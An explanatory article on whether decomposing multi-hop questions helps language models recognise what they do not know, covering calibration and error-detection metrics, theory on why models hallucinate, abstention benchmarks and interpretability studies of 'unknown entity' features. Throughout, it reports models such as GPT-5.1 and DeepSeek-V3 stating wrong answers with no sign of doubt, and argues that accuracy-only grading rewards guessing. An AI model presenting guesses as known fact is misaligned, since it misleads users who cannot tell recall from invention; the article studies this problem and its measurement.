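# Splitting questions into sub-questions and whether it helps language models recognise what they do not know

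## What is closed-book question answering, and how is recognising ignorance measured?

Closed-book question answering is the task of answering factual questions from memory, with no search engine and no documents to consult. A language model that does this draws only on what it picked up in training, and where its memory fails it will often produce something plausible instead. Madhwal, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps*, asked OpenAI's GPT-5.1 in what year work began on the second-longest road tunnel in the world. The model answered 2002. The reference answer is 1992, and nothing in the reply suggested doubt. Some of that flatness comes from the prompt, which told the model always to give its single best answer, even when unsure. Still, a user who reads "2002" has no way to tell it from an answer the model really knew. (GPT-5.1 and Google's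 Gemini 2.5 Pro were the strongest of the nine models in that study. Newer models have since superseded both.)

Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer (2020), in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters*, introduced the name "closed-book question answering" and compared the task to an exam for which the student has to memorise everything beforehand. Most earlier systems either received a passage containing the answer or looked one up. Roberts and colleagues gave Google's T5 model only the question. Their best version, with about 11 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), answered 62% of a set of quiz questions correctly. They wrote that the model "hallucinates realistic-looking answers when it is unsure".

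Answering the tunnel question takes two facts, which tunnel is second-longest and when work on it began. Each fact is a hop, and a question that needs two or more hops is a multi-hop question. The Yamate Tunnel is the bridge entity, because the second hop depends on it but the question doesn't name it. The term comes from *HotpotQA* (Yang, Qi and colleagues, 2018), which gives the example of asking for the birth date of Radiohead's singer, where Thom Yorke is the bridge. Errors compound over hops. If a model gets each hop right with probability p, independently of the others, its chance of answering the whole question correctly by working through all k hops is at most p^k (Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2021, *MuSiQue*). At p = 0.8, that is 64% for two hops and 41% for four.

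A knowledge gap is a fact that is needed to answer the question but that the model cannot recall. A hallucination is a plausible but false answer that the model presents as fact. Researchers also use the word for text that contradicts a supplied document, but closed-book questions come without one. Abstention means returning "I don't know" instead of an answer. The model may do this itself, or a rule outside the model may withhold its answer afterwards.

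### Missing facts, failed combinations and questions with no answer

Madhwal and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for the father of the father of Anwer Ali, an obscure figure from Mughal history, and it replied "the grandfather of Anwer Ali". When they split the question into its two sub-questions, the model answered "Unknown" to both. This is a knowledge gap, which rewording the question cannot fix because the model never stored the name.

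The tunnel question shows a different kind of failure. When GPT-5.1 was given the two sub-questions, it named the Yamate Tunnel and then answered 1992. It had the facts but did not combine them when asked the whole question at once. One correct run is weak evidence that the model can recall a fact reliably, but it does show that the model could recall it.

Some questions have no answer because their premise is false. *CRAG* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) includes a question about the name of Taylor Swift's rap album from before she turned to pop. There is no such album, so the right response is to reject the premise, and a model could know Swift's whole discography and still accept it. In reading-comprehension tests, a question can also be unanswerable because the text is incomplete. Trivedi and colleagues paired each of their questions with a copy whose accompanying text lacks a needed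 fact. The copy can't be answered from that text, but without any text it is an ordinary factual question.

In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) limit their experiments to questions that have a reference answer and test whether the model can produce it. Madhwal and colleagues also use only answerable questions, because they kept only CRAG's multi-hop questions and so left out its false-premise questions. In such work, "I don't know" means that an answer exists but the model cannot give it.

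### Who decides that an answer is wrong

Any score for self-knowledge depends on judging whether each answer is correct, and those judgements are less reliable than they seem. Roberts and colleagues reread 150 answers that automatic text matching had marked wrong and found that only 62% were actually wrong. The rest were rewordings of the right answer, correct answers missing from the key, or answers to questions that nobody could settle without knowing the date or article behind them.

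Newer studies often use another language model to grade answers. In *Fact, Fetch, and Reason*, Krishna, Krishna and colleagues (2024) checked one such grader against people and found 96% agreement. Madhwal and colleagues use Gemini 2.5 Flash with written rules that allow most numbers to be off by about 5% but require dates to match exactly. GPT-5.1's answer that the first Starbucks opened on 31 March 1971, one day late, therefore counted as an error just as much as missing the tunnel by ten years.

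### Calibration

One way to score self-knowledge is to collect a confidence with every answer and check the numbers. A model is well calibrated if about 70% of the answers it gives at 70% confidence are right, and likewise at every other level. The usual summary is expected calibration error, or ECE. Following the definition in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), one sorts the answers into bins by confidence, finds the gap in each bin between average confidence and the share of right answers, and averages the gaps, giving fuller bins more weight:

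ECE = sum over bins of (answers in bin ÷ all answers) × |share right − average confidence|

In an invented example, a model answers ten questions. It states 95% confidence in five answers, of which four are right, a gap of 0.95 − 0.80 = 0.15. It states 65% confidence in the other five, of which two are right, a gap of 0.65 − 0.40 = 0.25. Each bin holds half the answers, so ECE is 0.5 × 0.15 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.20, where zero would be perfect. ECE does not show the direction of the gaps, so *ConfidenceBench* (2026) adds a signed calibration gap, average confidence minus accuracy, which is positive for an overconfident model. Here it is 0.80 − 0.60 = 0.20, the same as ECE, because the model is overconfident in both bins. If it had been underconfident in one of them, the two gaps would have partly cancelled in the signed measure.

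Now suppose the model gives every answer 60% confidence. Six of the ten are right and all ten land in one bin, so ECE drops to zero, but the confidence scores no longer help identify the four wrong answers. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out this loophole, and *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) warns that a uniformly confident model can also look well calibrated when its accuracy is high.

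ECE also depends on the choice of bins. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) reports that stated confidences cluster at two or three values, such as 95 and 100, so a small shift in a bin's edge can move many answers into another bin. For GPT-5.2 on one benchmark, ECE changed by up to about 13% in relative terms between ten and twenty bins. Small differences in ECE between two methods therefore probably mean little.

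### Error detection

Error detection doesn't need confidence numbers. A rule keeps or withholds each direct answer, which is the answer the model gives when it gets the whole question at once. The score depends on how well the rule separates wrong answers from right ones. The "positive" class is a wrong direct answer, much as a positive medical test means disease.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions, 60 rightly and 40 wrongly, and some rule then abstains on 30 of them:

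| | Rule abstains | Rule keeps the answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer wrong | 24 | 16 | 40 |
| Direct answer right | 6 | 54 | 60 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

Precision is the share of abstentions where the model's answer was wrong, 24 of 30, or 0.80. Recall is the share of wrong answers that the rule withheld, 24 of 40, or 0.60. F1 is their harmonic mean, 2 × 0.80 × 0.60 ÷ (0.80 + 0.60), or 0.69. The user now sees 70 answers instead of 100, and 23% of them are wrong instead of 40%. Whether abstaining is worthwhile depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Under the automatic scoring in CRAG, a right answer scores 1, a wrong one −1 and "I don't know" 0, so the rule raises the average score from 0.20 to 0.38.

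F1 is limited because it depends partly on how many answers were wrong to begin with. A rule that abstained on every question would have a precision of 0.40 and a recall of 1 here, for an F1 of 0.57, without distinguishing wrong answers from right ones. Studies therefore also report AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that the method marks a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspect than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counting one half. This follows the definition by Terven and colleagues, who rank right answers above wrong ones, which gives the same number.

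A yes/no rule has only two levels of suspicion, so ties are common and the formula becomes very simple. Write r for the share of wrong answers the rule rejects and k for the share of right answers it keeps. It ranks the pair correctly when it rejects the wrong answer and keeps the right one, which has probability rk. It ties when it rejects both, with probability r(1 − k), or keeps both, with probability (1 − r)k. Adding half the ties gives

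AUROC = rk + ½[r(1 − k) + (1 − r)k] = ½(r + k)

AUROC is then the average of the share of wrong answers rejected (r) and the share of right answers kept (k). In the example, r = 0.60 and k = 54/60 = 0.90, so AUROC is 0.75. Abstaining on everything gives r = 1 and k = 0, so AUROC is 0.50, the same as a coin flip.

Published figures fit the identity. Madhwal and colleagues had GPT-5.1 answer 123 questions directly, and it got 104 right and 19 wrong. They then withheld each answer that differed in meaning from the one the model reached through sub-questions. They report a precision of 0.86 and a recall of 0.63, which corresponds to 14 abstentions, 12 of them on wrong answers. That makes r = 12/19 and k = 102/104, and their average is 0.81, which matches the reported AUROC. The method still failed to withhold 7 of the 19 wrong answers.

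Detecting errors also differs from detecting ignorance. If a rule withholds GPT-5.1's answer "2002", that counts as a success, even though the model could recall both facts about the tunnel. A high score shows that the rule finds wrong answers, but not whether the model lacked a fact or failed to combine facts it knew.

### The six question sets

Madhwal and colleagues took their questions from six existing datasets, and much other work on multi-hop questions uses some of the same datasets.

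- Bamboogle has 125 two-hop questions, such as which rocket launched the first spacecraft to approach Uranus. According to *ParallelSearch* (2025), people wrote them by joining two unrelated facts from a Wikipedia article and kept only those that a search engine's featured snippet got wrong.
- Mintaka is the work of Sen, Aji and Saffari (2022), in *Mintaka*, who had crowd workers write 20,000 questions from whatever sources they liked, for example on the quarterback of the team that won Super Bowl 50.
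- HotpotQA holds about 113,000 questions that crowd workers wrote while looking at pairs of Wikipedia paragraphs.
- CRAG has 4,409 questions of eight types. The study used 163 multi-hop ones whose answers change slowly or not at all.
- FRAMES, from Krishna and colleagues, has 824 questions that each draw on 2 to 15 Wikipedia articles, often with arithmetic or date reckoning on top. (The study's reference list cites a 2017 dialogue corpus of the same name, almost certainly by mistake.)
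- MuSiQue has about 25,000 questions of two to four hops, which Trivedi and colleagues composed from single-hop questions.

MuSiQue is the hardest of the six for GPT-5.1, which got 54% of its questions right when asked directly, against 85% on Bamboogle. It is hard because of how Trivedi and colleagues built it. They wanted to stop models from skipping hops, as was often possible in HotpotQA. *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning* (2019) examined 100 of HotpotQA's bridge questions and found that only 27% needed more than one hop when the paragraphs were provided. Trivedi and colleagues therefore removed second-hop questions that a trained model could answer with the bridge entity blanked out, and first-hop questions that a model could answer without the accompanying text. The second filter only blocks memorised answers in a reading test, but it makes a closed-book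 test harder because it removes many of the facts that models of the time already knew and leaves the more obscure ones. Longer chains add to the difficulty.

Madhwal and colleagues checked the 1,488 questions by hand and dropped 55 as ambiguous, time-dependent or malformed, leaving 1,433. Some loosely worded questions remained. When asked for the area of the most populous city in Punjab, GPT-5.1 answered 159 km² directly and 1,772 km² after first identifying the city as Lahore, while the reference answer is 310 km². The study classifies this as a knowledge gap. But Punjab is both an Indian state and a Pakistani province, and Lahore is in the Pakistani province, so the model's answers may well describe different cities.

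## Why does a model that lacks a fact answer confidently anyway?

The prompt in the tunnel question demanded an answer, which may partly explain why GPT-5.1 guessed, but models can also guess when the prompt lets them decline. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) begin *Why Language Models Hallucinate* by asking DeepSeek-V3, an open model with about 600 billion parameters, for the birthday of Adam Kalai, the paper's first author. They told it to reply only if it knew, but on three tries it gave three different dates, all wrong.

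Kalai and colleagues explain this through the two stages of training. In pretraining, a model learns to imitate a huge body of text, and they prove that a model that does this well must make some errors about facts that follow no pattern. Post-training, which turns the model into an assistant, could teach it to decline to answer when unsure, but they argue that the tests developers compete on give no credit for doing so. The evidence for this argument about incentives is much weaker than the proof about pretraining.

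### Writing true statements is at least as hard as recognising them

Take all the plausible statements a model might produce and divide them into valid ones, V, and errors, E. Now set a quiz in which half the items come from valid training text and half are errors picked uniformly at random. The task is to say which items are valid. Any language model can take this quiz, because it assigns every string a probability: count its verdict as "valid" when that probability is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, and as "error" otherwise. Write err_quiz for the share of items it misjudges and err for the chance that a statement it generates itself is wrong. Then

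err ≥ 2 × err_quiz − |V|/|E| − δ

The factor of 2 is there because half the quiz items are valid and half are wrong, so a model that cannot tell them apart misjudges about half of them, while its own output can be wrong all the time. The term |V|/|E| is small when wrong answers far outnumber right ones. For a birthday it is 1/364. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration in a weaker sense than ECE. Strings to which the model gives a probability above 1/|E| make up some share of its output and some share of the training text, and δ is the difference between those shares.

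The proof starts by writing twice the quiz error as the share of valid text the model rejects plus the share of errors it accepts. Each accepted error has a probability above 1/|E|, so the share of errors accepted is no larger than the model's chance of generating an accepted error. The share of valid text rejected is within δ of the model's chance of generating a rejected string. That string is either an error or one of at most |V| valid strings, each with a probability of at most 1/|E|. Adding these up gives the bound, 2 × err_quiz ≤ err + |V|/|E| + δ.

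The bound is tight for a single birthday. Suppose the training text never gave the date, and the model spreads its probability evenly over 365 days. Each day gets 1/365, just under the threshold of 1/364, so the model rejects every date, including the right one. It therefore misjudges the valid half of the quiz, which makes err_quiz one half. No date passes the threshold, so δ is zero. The bound is then 1 − 1/364 and the model's actual error rate is 364/365, both of which round to 99.7%.

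A model that always answers "I don't know" never makes an error, if that reply counts as valid. The bound still holds if the training text never contains the reply, because δ is then 1, since everything the model produces is absent from that text. A model can therefore avoid errors, but only by producing text unlike its training text. Pretraining works against this because it minimises a loss, the average of −log(probability) over the training text. The slope of that loss, when the probabilities above the threshold are scaled up or down together, equals δ. If δ is not zero, some rescaling would lower the loss, so the loss is not yet at its minimum.

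For this reason, Kalai and colleagues reject the common claim that hallucination is inevitable. A system that answers only from a calculator and a database of questions and answers, and otherwise says "I don't know", never hallucinates. Their lower bound on errors applies to base models, which have only been pretrained, and assumes that every training text is true. Real text contains falsehoods, so one would expect more errors than the bound requires.

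### Facts that appear only once

Kalai and colleagues estimate how many birthdays a model has never seen, using a method that goes back to Alan Turing. The share of observations that occur exactly once in a sample estimates the chance that the next observation will be new. If a collector nets 100 butterflies and 20 of them are each the only one of their species in the sample, the next butterfly has about a one in five chance of belonging to a new species.

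Suppose that 20% of the birthday statements in the training text concern people whose birthday appears only once. About 20% of further birthday questions from the same source will then concern people whose birthday the text never gave. A calibrated model guesses on those, and almost every guess is wrong, so one expects a base model to hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts. This holds even if the model has memorised the once-seen birthdays perfectly, because their share is used only to estimate how often questions will ask about missing birthdays.

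The exact theorem subtracts some corrections. Write s for the share of facts seen once and N for the number of training examples. With a probability of at least 99%,

err ≥ s − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

With 364 wrong dates for each person, the second term lowers the floor by about half a percentage point. The third term depends heavily on the sample size. It is 1.5 points for 100 million birthday statements, which leaves a floor of about 18% for a calibrated model, and nearly 12 points for one million, which leaves a floor below 8%. The floor is therefore close to 20% only when the sample is large. Kalai and colleagues also show that some calibrated model can get its error rate down to roughly s, so the floor in this setting cannot be much higher than s.

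The setting is idealised, since it treats each answer as random and independent of all the others. Many real facts can be partly inferred from related ones. A model that cannot recall when work on a tunnel began may still recall roughly when the tunnel opened, and can make a reasonable guess from that. But exact grading still counts a nearly right answer as wrong, and such hints may make a false answer more plausible without making it correct.

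Models also make errors about things their training did cover. DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials when asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK. DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers, spelled the word out letter by letter and counted one. Kalai and colleagues call this a poor-model error, meaning that the model is a bad fit for the task and a better one trained on similar data gets it right. The error on the tunnel question looks more like this than like a failure to recall a birthday, since GPT-5.1 got the question right when it worked in steps.

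### Why guessing pays

A base model that gives each date a probability of 1/365 is about as unsure as it could be. Its answer still seems confident because it outputs a single date, which looks the same whether its probability was 1/365 or 0.99. Post-training could teach the model to say "I don't know" when it is this unsure.

Post-training made calibration worse in at least one case. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions. The model's probabilities matched its accuracy closely before reinforcement learning, the part of post-training that rewards outputs for scoring well, and less closely afterwards.

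Kalai and colleagues put much of the blame on how developers grade models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else. If a model is 30% sure, a guess scores 0.30 points on average and "I don't know" scores 0. Abstaining is never the best response under this grading, even when a guess has only a 1 in 365 chance of being right. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten widely used benchmarks they examined grade this way. The tenth, WildBench, has a language model rate replies from 1 to 10, and even there "I don't know" may score below a fair reply with some hallucinated detail.

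OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a post that accompanied the paper, compares two models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024) introduced the test, which grades each reply as correct, incorrect or not attempted to see whether models "know what they know". The older model, o4-mini, got 24% right and 75% wrong, and abstained on 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and abstained on 52%. By accuracy alone, o4-mini scores slightly higher, although it gave nearly three times as many wrong answers.

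Some evaluators explicitly ask models to guess. Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified*, which uses Google's cleaned-up version of the test, follows each question with a prompt that begins "This is a guessing game, not a test". Asking for guesses is sensible because, if every model guesses, none loses points for being cautious, and accuracy better measures what each model can recall. The score misleads only readers who mistake it for a measure of reliability.

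The usual remedy is to take points off for errors. Let t be the confidence above which a model ought to answer, and set the penalty for a wrong answer at t/(1 − t). A model that is right with probability p then expects

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

from answering, and 0 from abstaining. Multiplying by (1 − t) shows that answering pays exactly when p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p > t. For the model that is 30% sure, the sums come out like this:

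| Threshold t | Penalty for an error | Expected score if it answers | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.30 | answer |
| 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.125 | answer |
| 0.50 | 1 | −0.40 | abstain |
| 0.75 | 3 | −1.80 | abstain |
| 0.90 | 9 | −6.00 | abstain |

(The 2025 paper prints a penalty of 2 for t = 0.75, but its own formula gives 3.)

Even a penalty of 1 point per wrong answer reverses the ranking of OpenAI's two models. Per 100 questions, gpt-5-thinking-mini scores 22 − 26 = −4 and o4-mini scores 24 − 75 = −51. At a penalty of 3, they score −56 and −201. Abstaining on every question would score 0 and beat both, so even the more cautious model answered too often for either penalty.

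### Stating the penalty in the question

It is a little unfair to mark a model down under a rule it hasn't been told. Several national exams use negative marking or once did, including India's engineering entrance exam and earlier versions of the American SAT, and they print the rule in the instructions. Most hallucination tests with penalties have not stated the rule, so Kalai and colleagues propose adding a line to each question that gives the threshold, the penalty for an error and the score of zero for "I don't know". They called this an explicit confidence target in 2025 and an open rubric in their 2026 article in *Nature*.

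Stating the rule also makes the ranking of models less arbitrary. If the penalty is hidden, the ranking depends on the value the evaluator happened to choose, because a higher penalty favours models that abstain more often. If the penalty is stated, one model can adapt to it and do best at every level. Kalai and colleagues also want this statement of the penalty added to the mainstream tests that developers already report, such as the programming benchmark SWE-bench. They doubt that another specialised hallucination test would change much while the main scores still favour guessing.

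The experiments for the *Nature* article test the open rubric on SimpleQA. According to the code's notes, *Reproducing the experiments for the paper "Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivises hallucinations"*, the researchers put all 4,326 questions to four models: Gemini 3 Pro Preview, GPT-5.2, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The penalties are 0, 1, 3 and 9, which correspond to thresholds of 0, 50%, 75% and 90%. In the open condition the prompt states the scoring, while in the closed condition it contains only the question. The closed answers therefore cannot depend on the penalty, so the researchers collect them once and score them under each penalty. GPT-4.1 grades the answers. The run cost about $2,800.

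A model that uses the rubric properly should abstain more as the penalty rises, and the answers it still gives should be right more than 50%, 75% and 90% of the time at the three higher penalty levels. Kalai and colleagues call this behavioural calibration. It can be measured by counting right and wrong answers at each threshold, without asking the model for a confidence number. The experiments also include a simple safeguard, which asks each question twice and returns "I don't know" if the two answers are inconsistent. Madhwal and colleagues use a related rule that compares the answers to two different forms of the question.

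This design measures how trained models respond to a stated penalty. It does not change their training, so it cannot show that they learned to guess because of right-or-wrong grading.

### How much of the blame belongs to grading?

OpenAI acknowledges in its post that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations". Benchmark scores change a model only when developers act on them, for instance by choosing between training runs or rewarding a model for passing similar tests. Kalai and colleagues prove that guessing is the best strategy when abstaining earns no credit, but they do not measure how strongly such scoring shaped any particular model. The direct test would be to train the same model twice, with and without credit for abstaining, and compare the results.

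OpenAI's two models are partly evidence against the theory. The popular benchmarks had not changed, yet OpenAI released a model that abstained on 52% of SimpleQA questions, where an older one had abstained on 1%. Developers can evidently resist the incentive when they want to. But as the theory predicts, the newer model gave up two points of accuracy, the measure usually reported for that test.

Other parts of post-training could produce the same habit. One possibility is fine-tuning, in which a model trains further on a smaller set of example answers. If those answers contain facts the model never stored, it is trained to assert things it cannot recall, which could matter even if no benchmark existed. Kalai and colleagues cite 2024 experiments by Zorik Gekhman and others in which simple fine-tuning on new information first lowered the hallucination rate and later raised it.

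The people who rate answers may also encourage confident guessing. Many models learn from human judgements of which of two replies is better, and a rater who has no time to check a date may well prefer the reply that gives one. The decline in GPT-4's calibration fits this explanation and the one about grading equally well, because reinforcement learning can carry either influence. The GPT-4 result also covers only multiple-choice questions, where the model picks a letter and writes no prose that could sound confident. However, Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that training on human ratings reduces some hallucinations, such as common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

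The theory also treats large and small errors alike, and it does not account for questions whose meaning depends on something outside the prompt, such as which Punjab the asker meant.

The pretraining result is the best-supported part of the explanation, and it gives us reason to expect that models won't know rare facts. Grading by accuracy alone very probably adds to the guessing, because it rewards guesses and developers follow these scores closely. It is still unknown whether grading adds more than fine-tuning data or raters' preferences do, and comparing finished models cannot settle this.

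### Where models stand

Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) at Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, accepted the argument about grading and built a benchmark, *AA-Omniscience*, around it. Its 6,000 questions cover 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software, and require short, exact answers, for example the 2020 Privy Council case on remoteness of damage in contract law. Models have no search tools. The prompt tells them to answer only if they are confident and that abstaining is better than being wrong, so a wrong guess goes against the instructions.

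The main score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. This amounts to a penalty of 1 and a threshold of 50%, though the prompt does not say so. The benchmark also reports a hallucination rate:

hallucination rate = wrong answers ÷ all questions not answered correctly

Jackson and colleagues calculate this rate by dividing wrong answers by all the answers that were not fully correct, including partly correct ones and abstentions. OpenAI uses the same term for wrong answers as a share of all questions, which gives lower numbers. On SimpleQA, gpt-5-thinking-mini has a rate of 26% by OpenAI's definition and 33% by that of Jackson and colleagues, because out of every 100 questions there were 78 it did not get right, and it answered 26 of those wrongly. For o4-mini, the two rates are 75% and 99%.

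At the launch in November 2025, only three of 36 models scored above zero. A model that abstained on every question would have scored zero and placed fourth. GPT-5 and Grok 4 tied for the highest accuracy, at 39%, but had hallucination rates of 81% and 64%. Despite the instruction to hold back, all but one model attempted at least 65% of the questions.

Scores have risen a great deal since then. In October 2026 the company launched a revised version, which drops questions that had become too easy, so its numbers are not comparable with earlier ones. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the best net score, 54, with a hallucination rate of 11%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 leads on accuracy with 68% but has a net score of 46. The other figures in this table follow from those by arithmetic and are approximate, because the published ones are rounded:

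| | Gemini 4 Carbon | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 59% | 68% |
| Wrong | 5% | 22% |
| Partly right or not attempted | 37% | 10% |
| Net score | 54 | 46 |
| Hallucination rate | 11% | 69% |

Claude Fable 5.1 can recall more, and yet when it fails to produce the right answer it usually gives a wrong one. The choice between the two depends on what an error costs. At a penalty of 3, Gemini's score would be about 45 and Claude's about 2. With no penalty, Claude wins. (Its entry allows for handing some questions to another model. When Artificial Analysis (2026) tested the earlier Claude Fable 5, that happened on 9% of the questions.)

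The same split appeared earlier in the year, on the first version of the test. In figures from Artificial Analysis, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy, 57%, but a net score of only 20, which implies a hallucination rate of about 86%. Gemini 3.1 Pro was almost as accurate, at 55%, but scored 33, which implies a rate of about 49%. Models that recall nearly the same number of facts can differ widely in how often they decline to answer. This difference is hard to explain by the common benchmarks alone, since all these developers face the same ones.

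A low hallucination rate doesn't prove that a model knows much, either. In one later snapshot from Artificial Analysis, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate, at 1%. OpenAI similarly points out that a model that knows no Māori can simply decline a question in that language, while one that knows a little has to work out whether it knows enough to answer.

A high hallucination rate does not prove overconfidence either. A model might be 75% sure of its answer to each of 80 questions, be right 75% of the time, and have no idea about 20 more. With a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, it should answer the 80 and abstain on the rest. It then gets 60 right and 20 wrong. Its hallucination rate is 50%, because it answered 20 of the 40 questions it did not get right, although its confidence was accurate throughout. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reports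 a 50% rate for Claude Opus 5, up 14 points from Opus 4.8, while its net score rose by 7. Opus 5 may have become more reckless, or it may have answered more questions on which it had a better than even chance. Distinguishing the two requires knowing how sure the model was of each answer, not just how many it got right and wrong.

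## Does a model carry an internal sign that it does not know?

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic, 2022) was an early attempt to measure how sure a model is of its answers. It estimated two probabilities in language models of up to 52 billion parameters. P(True) is the probability a model gives to "True" when it has answered a question and is then shown its own answer with the options "True" and "False". P(IK), short for "I know", is an estimate of the chance that the model will answer correctly, made from the question alone.

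In the largest model, answers with a P(True) above 50% were far more likely to be right than answers in general. But without examples in the prompt, P(True) was usually close to 50%. Twenty worked examples improved its calibration, and so did showing the model five of its own attempts at the question. If its attempts to name the third US president include Monroe, Jefferson, Adams and Washington, for example, that disagreement is a reason for doubt. The largest model also chose "none of the above" too rarely when a multiple-choice question offered it.

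To get P(IK), Kadavath and colleagues added an extra output to the model. They sampled 30 of the model's answers to each trivia question and trained the output to predict the fraction that were correct. On new trivia questions, P(IK) separated those the model could answer from those it couldn't with an AUROC of 0.864. The same predictor did well on arithmetic (0.928) but poorly on maths word problems (0.624) and on completing passages from stories (0.606), so part of what it had learned applied only to some tasks. It may also have learned which questions are hard for any model. To check this, they compared two similarly capable models trained on different text, and found each only somewhat better at predicting its own successes than the other's.

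### From probes to recognising names

Later work looked inside the model, where each layer updates a list of numbers, called a hidden state, for every token (a word or piece of a word). A probe is a small classifier that predicts something from those numbers. *Learning to Trust Your Feelings* (2024) labels a question "known" if all of a model's sampled answers are right and "unknown" if all are wrong. Linear probes distinguished the two with high accuracy, and their accuracy rose quickly between the early and middle layers. The labels leave out questions that the model gets right only sometimes, so this result covers only the easy cases. A probe also shows only that the information is present. Testing whether the model uses it requires changing the hidden state and seeing whether the answer changes.

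In *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024), Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues looked for an internal sign of not knowing in Google's Gemma 2 and Meta's Llama 3.1. They used sparse autoencoders, which express a hidden state as a sum of a few features from a list of many thousands. They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs, and counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. Some features were active almost only on known entities and others almost only on unknown ones, across all four types. The "known" feature responded to *12 Angry Men* and "Yellow Submarine", and the "unknown" feature to *20 Angry Men* and "Turquoise Submarine".

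These features affect what the model does. When Ferrando and colleagues strengthened the "unknown" feature in the smallest Gemma 2 chat model, it declined nearly all of 100 questions about unknown entities, but also a question about a famous basketball player. Strengthening the "known" feature made it invent facts about Wilson Brown, a player who doesn't exist. These changes were large, about twice the size of the hidden state, and their effects were weaker in the bigger models. Removing the "unknown" feature from the weights sharply reduced refusals, which is better evidence that the model normally relies on it. The feature also reduces attention to the entity's name in later layers, where the model retrieves facts about the entity.

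Circuit tracing on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku in 2025 suggests how such features lead to an answer or a refusal. "Can't answer" features are active by default when a user asks a question, and features for recognised names suppress them. Asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model replies that it has no record of such a person. Asked the same about Michael Jordan, it answers "Basketball". When researchers activated the recognition features for Batkin, the model named a sport more or less at random, in one case chess.

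This arrangement fails when the name is familiar but the fact is missing. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude 3.5 Haiku named a famous one on image recognition that he did not write. Its name-recognition features were weakly active, and suppressing them strongly enough made it decline. When asked the same question about a less famous researcher, it declined without any intervention. The mechanism is probably only part of the explanation, since activating the "unknown name" features was not enough to make the model decline the question about Jordan. But it fits a familiar kind of error, in which the model recognises a person and makes up the facts it lacks about them.

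### Errors that look like recall

A name can also bring the wrong fact with it. A model may say that Barack Obama was born in Chicago, because the name and the city often appear together in its training text. Errors of this kind are much harder to detect than errors about people the model has barely heard of, as Cheang, Chan and colleagues found in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025). (Their example of a correct answer from the same association, that Obama studied in Chicago, is also wrong. Obama taught there.)

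The researchers asked Llama 3 8B to complete 12,293 prompts with a fact, and it got 3,506 right. For each wrong answer, they blocked the flow of information from the subject's name and measured how far the model's predictions shifted. If the shift was larger than the average for right answers, they called the error "associated", meaning that the answer depended strongly on what the model had stored about the subject. Of the errors, 1,406 (16%) were associated and the other 7,381 were unassociated.

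| | Unassociated errors | Associated errors |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC of existing detection methods | 0.86–0.93 | 0.48–0.69 |
| Share the model declined after training to refuse them | 82% | 33% |

Cheang and colleagues conclude that hidden states mainly show whether the model is recalling something, not whether what it recalls is true. This result follows partly from their labelling, because associated errors are defined as those that depend on the subject as much as right answers do. However, they found that associated errors also resemble right answers in measures the labelling did not use, such as the strength of the hidden states at the subject's name.

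Associated errors are more common for famous subjects. They made up about 1% of all errors on the subjects with the fewest Wikipedia page views and about 29% on those with the most. A detector that does well on a test full of obscure names may therefore do worse for users who mostly ask about well-known people and places.

### The commit-abstain circuit

A model may have some internal sign that it cannot answer a question and still answer it. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, September 2026) looked for the parts of a model that determine whether it answers or abstains. The study tested ten models from five families, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, on 1,000 items from each of three datasets. KUQ has questions to which nobody knows the answer, such as unsolved problems and future events. SQuAD 2.0 pairs questions with passages, some of which do not contain the answer.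 For MuSiQue, the models received the documents that accompany each question, but the unanswerable items lacked one of the necessary documents.

Before a model writes a token, it gives every possible token a score called a logit. Nguyen and colleagues listed 17 tokens that typically open a refusal, such as "Unfortunately" and "Unknown", and treated all others as the start of an answer. The commit-abstain margin is then

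margin = highest logit of any answering token − highest logit of any declining token

The model favours answering when the margin is zero or more. On one unanswerable question, the margin in Qwen 3.5 4B was 3.25, which makes the most likely answering token about 26 times as probable as the most likely declining token (e^3.25). The sign of the margin matched whether the models then answered or declined in 97.6% of cases.

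The margin distinguished answerable from unanswerable questions with an average AUROC of 0.811, but it still favoured answering 27% of the unanswerable ones. That share averaged about 33% on KUQ, 39% on SQuAD 2.0 and 10% on MuSiQue. On MuSiQue, however, the models also leaned towards declining about 42% of the answerable questions.

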